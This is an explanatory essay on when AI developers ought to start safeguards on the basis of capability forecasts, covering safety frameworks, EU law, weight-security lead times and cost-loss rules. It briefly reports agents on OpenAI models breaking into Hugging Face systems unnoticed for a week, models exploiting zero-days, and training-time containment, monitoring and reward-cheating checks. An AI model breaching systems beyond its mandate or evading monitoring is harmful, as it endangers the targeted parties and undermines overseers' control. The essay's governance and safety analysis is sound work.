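# Triggering AI safeguards on forecasts of dangerous capabilities

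## What it means to act on a forecast of an AI capability

A forecast trigger is a rule that requires an AI developer to put safeguards in place because a future model will probably have a dangerous ability, before tests have shown that ability in any existing model. The safety promises that AI companies have published since 2023 mostly commit them to testing a model after building it and strengthening safeguards if the results are worrying. Whether a company can sensibly promise to act earlier depends on how well anyone can predict a new model's abilities and how long the safeguards take to build.

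### The if-then promise

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-then commitments for AI risk reduction* (2024) gives the usual promise as "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place". If Y is not ready, the developer will delay releasing the model or stop developing it. The paper's example is a model that could coach a malicious amateur well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer with such a model may offer it only in ways that reliably keep that advice from a determined user. The developer must also store the model where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can remove the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot store the model this securely should not keep it.

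Part of the promise's appeal is political, because people who expect the capability within months and people who think it will never arrive can both sign it. The sceptics can sign because they expect it to require little beyond testing.

A company's published set of such promises is called a frontier safety framework, where "frontier" refers to the most capable current general-purpose models. METR, a non-profit that helped invent the idea, surveys these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The December 2025 version counts twelve companies with a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines as abilities, fixed in advance, at which extra safety measures become necessary. That paper acknowledges that ability is an imperfect proxy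 for risk, but recommends using it partly because ability is easier to measure.

A model crosses a capability threshold when it first has the ability, whether or not anyone has tested for it. With an observed trigger, a promise to add a safeguard takes effect only when a test shows that the model has crossed the threshold. The weakness of this rule is that the model has the ability without the safeguard from the crossing until the test, and then for however long the safeguard takes to put in place.

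### Where abilities come from and how developers test for them

Developers train a large language model in two stages, pre-training and post-training, and either can add abilities. In pre-training, they repeatedly adjust the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection. The loss, which is the model's average error at this task, falls as the developer uses more training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that go into training). It falls regularly enough for researchers to predict it before a run starts, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of models. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks with software tools. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards successful attempts.

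A developer can't tell from the loss whether a model has a particular ability, so it has to test. The simplest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A capability evaluation usually goes further and takes longer. Experts probe the model at length, or some people attempt a task with its help while others attempt it without. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes automated biology tests on several snapshots, which are copies of the model from different points in training. The expert probing and the trials with human participants were too slow to repeat this way, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot and used the automated scores to argue that the released model was comparable. Testers can also miss an ability because of poor prompting or a missing tool. The *System Card* reports that Anthropic found oversights late in the process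 that had put it at risk of underestimating its models.

A model's safeguards are separate from its abilities. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, are one model in two configurations. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. Users notice filters that block requests, but safeguards also include protecting the weights against theft, monitoring what agents do, and pausing training.

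### Counting the days

Mythos Preview, the predecessor of that pair, illustrates the timing problem. During its training, Anthropic saw early signs that the model would be very capable, and for the first time it held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use a model widely, which they began doing on 24 February 2026. Testing showed that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April, 42 days after internal use began, Anthropic announced that only a small group of partners would get the model, for defensive work. General users had to wait another 63 days, until Fable 5 came out on 9 June. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company went from judging no existing safeguards sufficient to a public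 release in under three months.

The first wide internal use, on 24 February, came 105 days before the release of a public model of this class with safeguards, on 9 June. The figure is rough because the model may well have reached this level of capability before the first date, and the filters may have worked for a while before the second. The public was not exposed during this period because Anthropic held Mythos Preview back, though according to a footnote in the system card, the company's framework did not require it to. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic warned that people could misuse that model's cybersecurity abilities if it had no safeguards. If a developer had released Mythos Preview as soon as its staff could use it, the public would have had access to it without safeguards for about 105 days.

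Some security measures take much longer than 105 days to prepare. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for security that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers. It concentrates on the parts that a company must plan years ahead, such as constructing facilities and buying hardware. In an earlier conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that a cross-industry task force aimed to give American laboratories the option of such protection within three years, which is more notice than any test on a finished model can give.

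A developer may not notice an ability for a while, even when its model is actively using it. During a security test in the summer of 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week later.

### Forecast triggers, buffers, precaution and compute limits

Under a forecast trigger, a developer must start a safeguard when a dangerous capability is predicted, rather than when a test detects it. The trigger needs a capability threshold, a later model or date, a stated probability that the threshold will have been crossed by then, and a safeguard that the developer must start once that probability reaches a cutoff. In a hypothetical case, the developer must begin work now on encrypted storage for the weights of a model due in March if the forecast gives at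 least a 20 per cent chance that the model will be able to break into well-defended systems on its own. The choice of cutoff, such as 20 rather than 5 per cent, depends on how harmful it would be to act unnecessarily compared with failing to act in time. Companies can also use forecasts more loosely. The Carnegie Endowment's primer describes a hypothetical developer that expects the dangerous ability in N years and staffs its security teams to match. The company may drop such a plan when money gets tight, whereas a forecast trigger obliges it to act.

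Frameworks already contain a similar device, the safety buffer. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) suggests setting deliberately low "buffer thresholds" so that a developer acts before a model reaches the level of real concern. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a version in Google DeepMind's framework, which uses early-warning evaluations with alert thresholds. A buffer still depends on the measured score of an existing model, but choosing its width requires an assumption about how fast scores will rise. Suppose that the danger level is 80 points on some test, that scores rise by 5 points a month from one model to the next, that the developer tests every three months, and that the safeguard takes four months to build. A developer whose model just misses the alert may wait three months for the next test and then four more for the safeguard.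 The margin therefore has to cover seven months of growth, or 35 points, which puts the alert at 45. If growth doubles, the margin must be 70 points and the alert must be at 10, where almost any model would trigger it. Any developer that sets a margin is therefore making a forecast, which others can check only if the developer writes down the growth rate.

A precautionary judgement concerns a model that already exists. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. One way a model can reach that level is by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began to monitor every use of the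 model as an agent. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), further tests had convinced the company that Astra did meet the level. Testing could reduce the doubt in August because Astra already existed, but there is nothing to test when a model has not been trained. "Cannot rule out" was therefore a judgement about what Astra could already do, not a forecast that it would reach the level later, although acting on either requires a willingness to adopt safeguards on the basis of a probability.

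A fixed compute limit imposes duties on developers whose training runs exceed a set size. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and US Executive Order 14110 set reporting thresholds at $10^{26}$, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A developer knows its compute budget before training starts, so a limit gives advance notice, as a forecast does. The limit also rests on a forecast that runs above this size tend to produce dangerous abilities and runs below it do not. But lawmakers made that forecast once, attached no probability to it, and did not update it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, warns that better algorithms can yield high-risk systems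 with less compute than assumed. A limit can then miss small dangerous models and overload evaluators with large harmless ones. The Forum would use compute as a first filter at most.

### One planned model, or the whole field

Forecasts of capabilities come in two kinds, and they suit different safeguards.

A developer can try to predict the capabilities of one planned model by training a few small models in the same way, measuring how the results change with size, and extending the curve. The UK government's document recommends a similar approach, in which developers evaluate earlier or comparable models before training a frontier model to see how dangerous abilities grow with scale, then run tests during training to find out where the predictions were wrong. Outsiders can hardly do this because they do not know the training recipe. Such a forecast probably gives months of notice, because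 a developer settles the recipe only shortly before it starts the run. That may be enough time for a new filter or a monitoring system.

The alternative is to extend a trend across the models that companies have released over the years and predict when any company's model will reach a given level. Outsiders can do this from public scores, and they can forecast years ahead, which is the notice needed for a secure data centre. But a trend is a rather poor guide to any particular model. Anthropic tracks such a trend for its own models, and Mythos Preview's gains were above it. The company called examining trends for signs of acceleration "highly noisy and backward-looking".

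### The case for and the case against

The main argument for forecast triggers is that they put safeguards in place in time, which for some safeguards an observed trigger cannot do even in principle. OpenAI's framework, as quoted by METR, requires protection at the Critical level while a model is still in development, regardless of release plans. This includes protecting the training run that produces the capability, and the resulting model cannot be tested before that run. *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* explains that protection matters at this stage because a high-risk model can do harm if it is stolen or leaked, even if it is never deployed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the extra protection for Astra came after the finding. On 18 August, eleven days after the finding, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)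 still listed a significant number of Astra workloads as paused until engineers could move them into secure environments.

A defender of observed triggers can answer that the pause is the safeguard. If a developer really stops whenever it lacks protection, the loss is mostly time, and eight of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey name conditions for halting development. This is a fair answer, but it depends on the developer keeping its word under considerable pressure. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A pause also doesn't cover the weeks between the model crossing the threshold and the test that detects it. If a forecast had prompted the same engineering in the spring, the pause might have been shorter.

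A forecast may be wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that researchers can predict overall loss, but that sudden changes during training break this kind of extrapolation for individual abilities, which are what thresholds describe. It also reports that abilities generally emerge at similar stages when researchers repeat a training run from a different random start, but that some runs differ substantially, so a forecast from a single run deserves less trust than its smooth curve suggests. False alarms cost money. OpenAI estimates the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the computation being monitored. Missing a threshold crossing could be far worse, especially if the developer has tested less because the forecast was low.

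The developer that wants to train the model also selects the pilot runs, benchmark, curve and cutoff used in the forecast. *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* asks for thresholds so specific that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. A test on an existing model might meet that standard, since a third party can repeat it. But two honest forecasters with the same pilot runs may well disagree, and a less honest developer can pick the more convenient forecast. How much this favours triggers based on observed capabilities is harder to say than it used to be. Mythos Preview reached the ceiling of many of Anthropic's most objective evaluations, and the company acknowledged that its assessments of what a model can do rely increasingly on subjective judgement.

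## What safety frameworks and laws say about forecasts

Several safety frameworks call for developers to forecast what their models will be able to do. Fewer require developers to act on the forecast, and even fewer state a probability at which a safeguard must start.

### Anthropic's buffer and its replacement

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and a model that crosses a capability threshold needs the safeguards of a higher level. ASL-3 security, for example, should stop criminal groups from stealing the weights, but not state hackers who target the company specifically. The first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023, scheduled tests by growth in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as extra operations. A model has four times the effective compute of an older one if it performs as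 well as the older one would have with four times the training compute. The policy also called for a buffer large enough that a model's effective compute could grow sixfold without the model crossing the threshold.

Suppose that a model with effective compute $C$ passes its tests and that the developer tests again at $4C$. The buffer puts the threshold above $6C$, so the next model still has a factor of $6C/4C = 1.5$ to spare when its own tests begin. The buffer only works if someone can predict from a model at $C$ what a model at $6C$ would do. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. Its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal because abilities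 were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

The same review found that some tests had left out basic elicitation, such as taking the best of several attempts. A forecast based on scores that are too low will predict the threshold crossing too late. Anthropic had also finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and responded by extending the interval to six months so that staff would not rush the elicitation. That motive is reasonable, but a longer interval needs a wider margin, and by version 2.2 the policy no longer specified a numerical margin.

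Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) calls for full tests when a model has at least four times the effective compute of the last one fully tested, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation have accumulated. To keep its existing safeguards, Anthropic must then show that the model is far enough below the threshold for stronger ones. This includes making "informal forecasts" of whether further training and elicitation will raise the test results before the next round. A footnote specifies estimates of how much widely available elicitation techniques may improve and how the model will do on the same tasks when the next round begins. Anthropic hopes to improve these forecasts until they "can be relied upon for risk judgments", which implies that they are not yet reliable enough.

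The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the case is good enough. They then share their decision and the evidence with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to govern the company. If Anthropic cannot make the case, it must act as though the model had crossed the threshold. The forecast is part of the case, so an alarming one carries some weight. But the policy does not specify how alarming it must be, and the two officers could still decide to continue if the forecast gave a 30 per cent chance of a crossing before the next tests. Under another footnote, if a model is "just barely below the threshold", the Responsible Scaling Officer may limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the ASL-3 measures are ready. This would be close to a forecast trigger if the limit were mandatory.

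Version 2.2 also uses an easier ability as a warning of a harder one. Anthropic expects a model to manage a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours before it can automate AI research. The company aims to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model can do these tasks. This rule doesn't require extrapolating a curve, but it works only if the easier ability arrives early enough before the harder one to leave time for the security work.

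Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. It now publishes detailed safety goals in Frontier Safety Roadmaps and quantifies the risk from all its deployed models in Risk Reports. In three revisions by the end of May, it clarified that it can pause development even when the policy does not require it, gave the Trust power to request outside review of Risk Reports, and changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The log's entries for these versions contain nothing about a buffer or forecasts between tests.

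One threshold in version 3 is a rate of progress, which makes forecasting more important. A model crosses it if AI compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that this means doubling the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. Researchers who work twice as fast may not double the rate of progress, because they may still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

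Testers cannot measure such a rate by testing a model for a week. Suppose an index of AI capabilities rose by 10 points a year in the base period. At the doubled pace, it would rise by 5 points in three months rather than 2.5, and a single strong or weak release could easily hide the difference. Testers would also need to show that AI had caused the acceleration. By the time they were sure, the company might have been past the threshold for many months, so an observed trigger suits this threshold poorly. A forecast could come earlier, but it would have to extrapolate from the same noisy index.

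Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are a milder version of the buffer. An alert means that a model may reach a critical level of ability before the next round of tests. As with any buffer, the developer makes a forecast only when it chooses the score that triggers the alert.

### OpenAI's changing framework

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, gave forecasts a larger role than Anthropic's policy did. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a summary in a database of AI policy documents, lists forecasting catastrophic risks alongside tracking, evaluating and mitigating them. OpenAI promised to harden its security if a model reached the High level of risk or the company forecast that it would, and to finish the hardening by the time the model got there. It made a similar promise about mitigations for the Critical level. These promises were forecast triggers, except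 that OpenAI did not say how likely a model had to be to reach a level before that counted as a forecast.

OpenAI also promised to evaluate its frontier models at every doubling of effective compute during training, in a passage quoted in the commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. More frequent tests leave less growth to predict between them. As compute grows from $C$ to $16C$, a developer that tests at every doubling tests the model four times, rather than the two times it would with tests at every quadrupling. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* defends the more frequent testing by citing in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. This ability emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, so a dangerous one might conceivably appear over a threefold increase or less. That is a fair reason to test often, although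 it rests on one ability.

The main rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 depends on the capability level that a model "reaches". If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards before deploying it. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. As worded, the rule does not require a forecast, because a test on a partly trained model can show that it has reached a level. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

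In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and the first signs of Astra's abilities, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" its safety framework to cover training and deployment together and to better reflect the capabilities of future models. It does not seem to have published the new version by the end of November. OpenAI still applied the existing Critical threshold to Astra on 1 September, and on 5 November it also rated another model Critical under the framework, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Its practice has changed in the meantime. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next one.

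### Safety cases for training runs

The most detailed of OpenAI's new rules concern reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument with evidence about a system's risks, as used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and doubted that safety cases for AI could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings its own complexity.

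According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese business news site Wallstreetcn, the documentation must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under alignment training, staff look for flawed tasks that would reward a model for cheating. Containment means securing the isolated environments in which models run and the research systems around them. Monitoring must raise alerts when a model misbehaves, and a run must pause automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

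Someone from another team then writes a dissent report, pointing out holes in the argument and independently assessing the risk, and the training team must answer it. The case goes to senior leaders, including a research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must start its plan for pausing all affected runs. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* adds that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment.

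These rules apply before anyone has shown that a run is dangerous, but the three things that the documentation must cover do not include a predicted level of ability. They arguably should, because a sandbox that contains today's snapshot of a model may not contain the same model after another month of training. The guidelines recommend attacking the sandbox with snapshots from frontier runs, which tests it against the model as it is now. To argue that the sandbox will work until the end of the run, the team has to assume something about how capable the model will become, and the dissent report would be a natural place to question that assumption. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that full adoption would put the industry far ahead of current practice, but doubted that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

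OpenAI has also proposed a kind of threshold that would be much easier to forecast. Its *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) argues that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond successive capability thresholds. It would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It equals $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the model's average loss per token (a word or part of a word). A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens.

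Overall loss is predictable, so researchers could probably forecast when a model will cross a perplexity threshold better than when it will cross a threshold like "can break into well-defended systems". But it is hard to say which perplexity corresponds to which danger, and OpenAI gave no numbers. The proposal would also require all companies to measure perplexity on the same text and in the same way.

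### A template that makes training wait for a forecast

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* makes the strictest use of forecasts, but it binds nobody. It is a fill-in template for developers whose models are still behind the best ones. It lists no author and no company that has adopted it, and it leaves blanks for most of the scores, the responsible staff and the outside auditor.

A developer that adopts the template begins with cheap benchmarks of general ability and of skills related to weapons, hacking and AI research. It fits scaling laws to its results to forecast how much training compute its models would need to exceed chosen scores. It discusses these estimates with the auditor every three to six months, and staff periodically tell the chief executive when they expect a model to reach the scores. So far the forecast only helps people prepare, because the stricter measures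 start only when a model reaches one of the scores.

The stricter measures instead make scaling depend on a forecast. Before scaling up a leading model, the developer must write a "pre-scaleup safety case" that uses test results, scaling laws and records of what the model did to establish that the next round of scaling will not cross a hazardous threshold unless the necessary mitigations are in place. An outside organisation must approve the case, and the developer must stop training at the limit the case supports. If the case justifies only a threefold increase, for instance, training stops there even if no test has found a dangerous ability.

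This reverses the burden of proof. Under an ordinary forecast trigger, somebody has to show that a model is likely to cross the threshold before the developer must act, so a developer with poor forecasting methods can carry on. Under the template, the same developer has to stop or install the safeguards early, which gives it a reason to improve its methods. However, Anthropic could not confidently predict a sixfold increase in 2024, and a strict reviewer with no better tools might refuse modest scale-ups. A lenient reviewer might approve nearly everything, because the template does not specify what probability of a crossing is low enough. According to the template, its stricter measures may be inadequate for companies that develop the most advanced models.

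### European law

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model meets the Act's compute limit or it becomes known that the model will meet it. The duty can therefore begin before training ends, or even before it starts. The forecast is easy because the developer only has to predict compute, not what the model will be able to do. A common approximation of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A planned model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about $6 \times 10^{11} \times 2 \times 10^{13} = 1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is over the limit of $10^{25}$.

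The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closer to a forecast of capabilities. Signatories are asked to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their existing ones. Regulators can use the estimate to anticipate greater risk, and can later compare it with what happened. The estimate does not by itself oblige the developer to start a safeguard.

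In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The *Frontier Governance Framework*'s processes for assessing and mitigating risk apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and in some cases internally, so a safeguard for a model that OpenAI has yet to train would have to come from the Preparedness Framework or the new training rules.

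| Text | Forecast required | Probability cutoff stated | Action bound to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 version | Yes, implied by the sixfold buffer | No, a margin in effective compute | Yes, stronger safeguards if the margin is missing |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Yes, informal | No | Partly, as one part of the case for keeping existing safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 onwards | None mentioned in the log of changes | – | – |
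| Google DeepMind's alert thresholds | Implied by the choice of alert score | No, a test score | No, the measured score sets off the alert |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Yes | No | Yes, security and mitigations ready by the crossing |
| OpenAI, April 2025 (main rule) | No, the rule applies when a model reaches a level | No | No |
| OpenAI, September 2026 guidelines | Safety documentation, with no capability forecast listed | No | No, though the run needs approval to continue |
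| METR template | Yes, using scaling laws | No | Yes, training stops at the approved limit |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Of compute only | No, the duty starts once the developer knows | Yes, notification within two weeks |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, when a model will reach a higher risk tier | No | No |

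## Choosing when to act: lead time, costs and the probability cutoff

None of the frameworks or laws described so far sets a probability at which a developer must start a safeguard. People who use weather forecasts have a standard way to choose this probability, the cost-loss rule, which compares the cost of protection with the loss it would prevent. Adding the lead time to the rule gives a start date.

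### The cost-loss rule

In *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020) illustrate the rule with an organiser deciding whether to cancel Saturday's event. Cancelling costs $C$ whatever the weather. Going ahead costs nothing in good weather and $L$ in bad weather, so its expected cost is $pL$, where $p$ is the forecast probability of bad weather. The organiser should cancel when $pL > C$, or $p > C/L$. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give an example where the loss is ten times the cost of acting, so the organiser should act once the probability exceeds 10 per cent. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on machine-learned weather forecasts, traces the rule to Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977.

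An organiser who cancels avoids the whole loss, but an AI safeguard may prevent only part of it. Let $e$ be the share it prevents. A developer that acts pays $C$ and still expects to lose $p(1-e)L$, while one that does nothing expects to lose $pL$. Acting is cheaper when

$$C + p(1-e)L < pL, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{eL}.$$

Suppose the safeguard costs 1 and prevents half of a loss that would otherwise be 20. The cutoff is then $1/(0.5 \times 20)$, or 10 per cent. If the safeguard prevented only a quarter of the loss, the cutoff would be 20 per cent.

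At a cutoff this low, forecasts can be worth having even if most alarms are false. Say a developer trains 100 models, of which 10 cross the threshold. It acts on 40 warnings, 8 of them correct, and misses the other 2 crossings. The safeguards cost 1 each, the 8 protected crossings still cause a loss of 10 each, and the 2 misses cost 20 each, for a total of 160. Never acting would cost 200, and so would protecting all 100 models. This calculation follows the method that CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather research, uses to value forecasts, but adds the loss that a half-effective safeguard doesn't prevent.

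### Adding the lead time

Many safeguards run for years, so it helps to treat $C$ and $L$ as monthly amounts. The safeguard costs 1 a month to run, and a model past the threshold without it causes an expected loss of 20 a month. The safeguard is then worth having in any month by which the probability of a crossing has reached 10 per cent. To have it working by then, the developer has to start one lead time earlier. If the lead time is $\ell$, the developer starts at the first date $t$ for which

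$$P(\text{crossing by } t + \ell) \ge \frac{C}{eL}.$$

Suppose the forecast gives a 3 per cent chance of a crossing by month 6, 10 per cent by month 12, 25 per cent by month 18 and 50 per cent by month 27. With a nine-month lead time, the developer starts work on the safeguard in month 3 and has it in place in month 12. Under an observed trigger, if the crossing comes in month 27 and a test detects it immediately, the safeguard is in place only in month 36, nine months after the crossing.

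In that case the developer with the forecast trigger has paid for 15 months of protection before the crossing. By month 36 it has spent 24 on the safeguard and lost 90 to harm the safeguard fails to prevent, or 114 in all. The developer with the observed trigger has lost 180. Waiting for the test would have been cheaper only if the crossing had come after month 93. However, a developer that follows the rule accepts a 10 per cent chance that the crossing comes before month 12.

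If the lead time is 24 months, the developer should have started a year ago. If it starts today, there is about a 42 per cent chance that the crossing will happen before the safeguards are ready, assuming the forecast probability rises in a straight line between the forecast's dates.

Suppose the developer would otherwise pause until the safeguard is ready, at a cost of, say, 15 a month. Having the safeguard ready would then save only 5 a month, because the protected model still causes a loss of 10. The cutoff rises to 20 per cent, which the forecast reaches around month 16, so work starts in month 7 instead of month 3. A credible pause is therefore a reason to start later, but in this example there is still a case for acting on a forecast.

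The start date depends on the lead time, so a forecaster should publish probabilities for several dates. A forecast of "no crossing expected this year" is little use to someone planning a two-year project. Nelson and Winter (1960) similarly suggested in *Weather Information and Economic Decisions* that communicating forecasts in a better form could make them more valuable without making them more skilful.

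### How long real safeguards take

Protecting model weights against capable states has the longest lead times on record. The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed about thirty experts and defined five security levels. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, one at SL3 can stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and one at SL5 can stop top state hackers. RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible, that parts of it might take years, and that companies would probably need help from the national security community.

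How many years is less clear. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024), a former member of Anthropic's security team, cites RAND's work for an estimate of up to five years of research and development, though he said he could not judge the figure himself. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, also gives five years, but for putting the measures in place. The task force behind the SL5 standard began in March 2025 and is aiming for 2028 or 2029, roughly three to five years later. It wants laboratories that have done the preparation to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

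The preparation takes so long partly because the standard calls for processors that decrypt the weights only internally, so that an attacker who controls the surrounding computer still can't read them. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such features take years to develop and that a laboratory has to approach the chip makers before they finalize the design. Laboratories are also far from meeting the standard. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most of the leading ones were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

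The standard's main use case is a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. With a three-year lead time, work on safeguards for 2028 had to begin in 2025, when no test could have found this ability in an existing model.

There is less evidence on misuse classifiers, which screen users' requests and a model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic promised its ASL-3 safeguards in September 2023 and first released a model under them, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Those 20 months are an upper limit on the development time, because the company probably wasn't working on classifiers throughout. Anthropic wrote in its report on the release that it expected the first version to be imperfect and planned to improve it in use. A new classifier may therefore prevent less harm in its first weeks than later, which is a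 reason to have it running before it is needed.

Updating a classifier should be quicker than building one. When someone finds a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards), Anthropic can generate similar prompts and train a new classifier on them. The company calls this process rapid but doesn't say how many days it takes.

The right time to act depends on when the danger begins as well as on the lead time. A developer can hold a model back until its filter works, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But thieves can take the weights as soon as they exist, even before release. A developer willing to delay release can therefore usually wait for a test before starting on a filter, but it can't wait to start on weight security, even if the lead time is the same.

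| Safeguard | Evidence on lead time | Can it wait for a test? |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing work or restricting access | Little or none; OpenAI paused some Astra work when it announced its finding | Yes |
| Updating a working misuse classifier | Rapid, according to Anthropic, with no figure | Yes |
| Building a first misuse classifier | At most 20 months at Anthropic | Yes, if the developer delays release |
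| Switching to SL5 after full preparation | Six months, as a target of the SL5 task force | No, it needs a forecast for the planned model |
| Preparing for SL5 | Roughly three to five years | No, it needs a forecast for the whole field |

### Waiting for a better forecast

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, calls the cost-loss model a useful introduction with obvious limitations. One limitation is that the basic rule assumes no later forecast will come. But a developer may know that new pilot runs will finish in three months, and may prefer to see the results before spending anything.

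Jewson and colleagues extend the rule to cover this choice. Waiting can end in a late start at a higher price, or in a decision not to act that turns out to be wrong. Let $C_1$ be the price of starting after the next forecast, $q$ the chance that this forecast will be high enough to act on, and $r$ the chance of a crossing if it is not. With the avoidable loss $eL$ in place of their $L$, the expected cost of waiting is

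$$qC_1 + (1-q)\,r\,eL.$$

Suppose starting now costs 1, starting in three months costs 3 because of the rush, and the avoidable loss is 10. There is a 20 per cent chance that the pilot runs will raise the probability of a crossing to 60 per cent, and an 80 per cent chance that they will lower it to 3 per cent. The developer should wait, even though today's probability of 14.4 per cent is above the 10 per cent cutoff, because the expected cost of waiting is only $0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 0.03 \times 10 = 0.84$. If the rush raised the price to 5, waiting would cost 1.24 and the developer should start now. It should also start now if a late safeguard could not be finished in time at any price, which is roughly the case for chip features.

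In tests on artificial weather data, this method did at least as well as several simpler strategies. On real temperature forecasts it did better overall, though in some settings the best of the simpler strategies beat it. But weather services can estimate from past errors how much a forecast is likely to change by the next day, whereas AI developers have no comparable record for dangerous capabilities and would have to guess $q$ and $r$. A developer that wants to wait should at least name the evidence it is waiting for and the date it will arrive, and show that there would still be time to prepare the safeguard afterwards.

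### Repeated false alarms

Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, treat the fable as a cost-loss problem. Each time the villagers run to the hillside, they lose the work they would otherwise have done, and after a few false alarms they stop coming. Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were. Villagers who followed the cost-loss rule would keep responding as long as the warnings were right often enough.

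Similarly, if a company's engineers postpone a product to build a safeguard and the dangerous capability does not appear, the security team could find it harder to get money the next time. If each false alarm does damage worth $d$, the cutoff becomes $(C+d)/(eL+d)$. With $d = 1$ and the earlier numbers, it rises from 10 to about 18 per cent.

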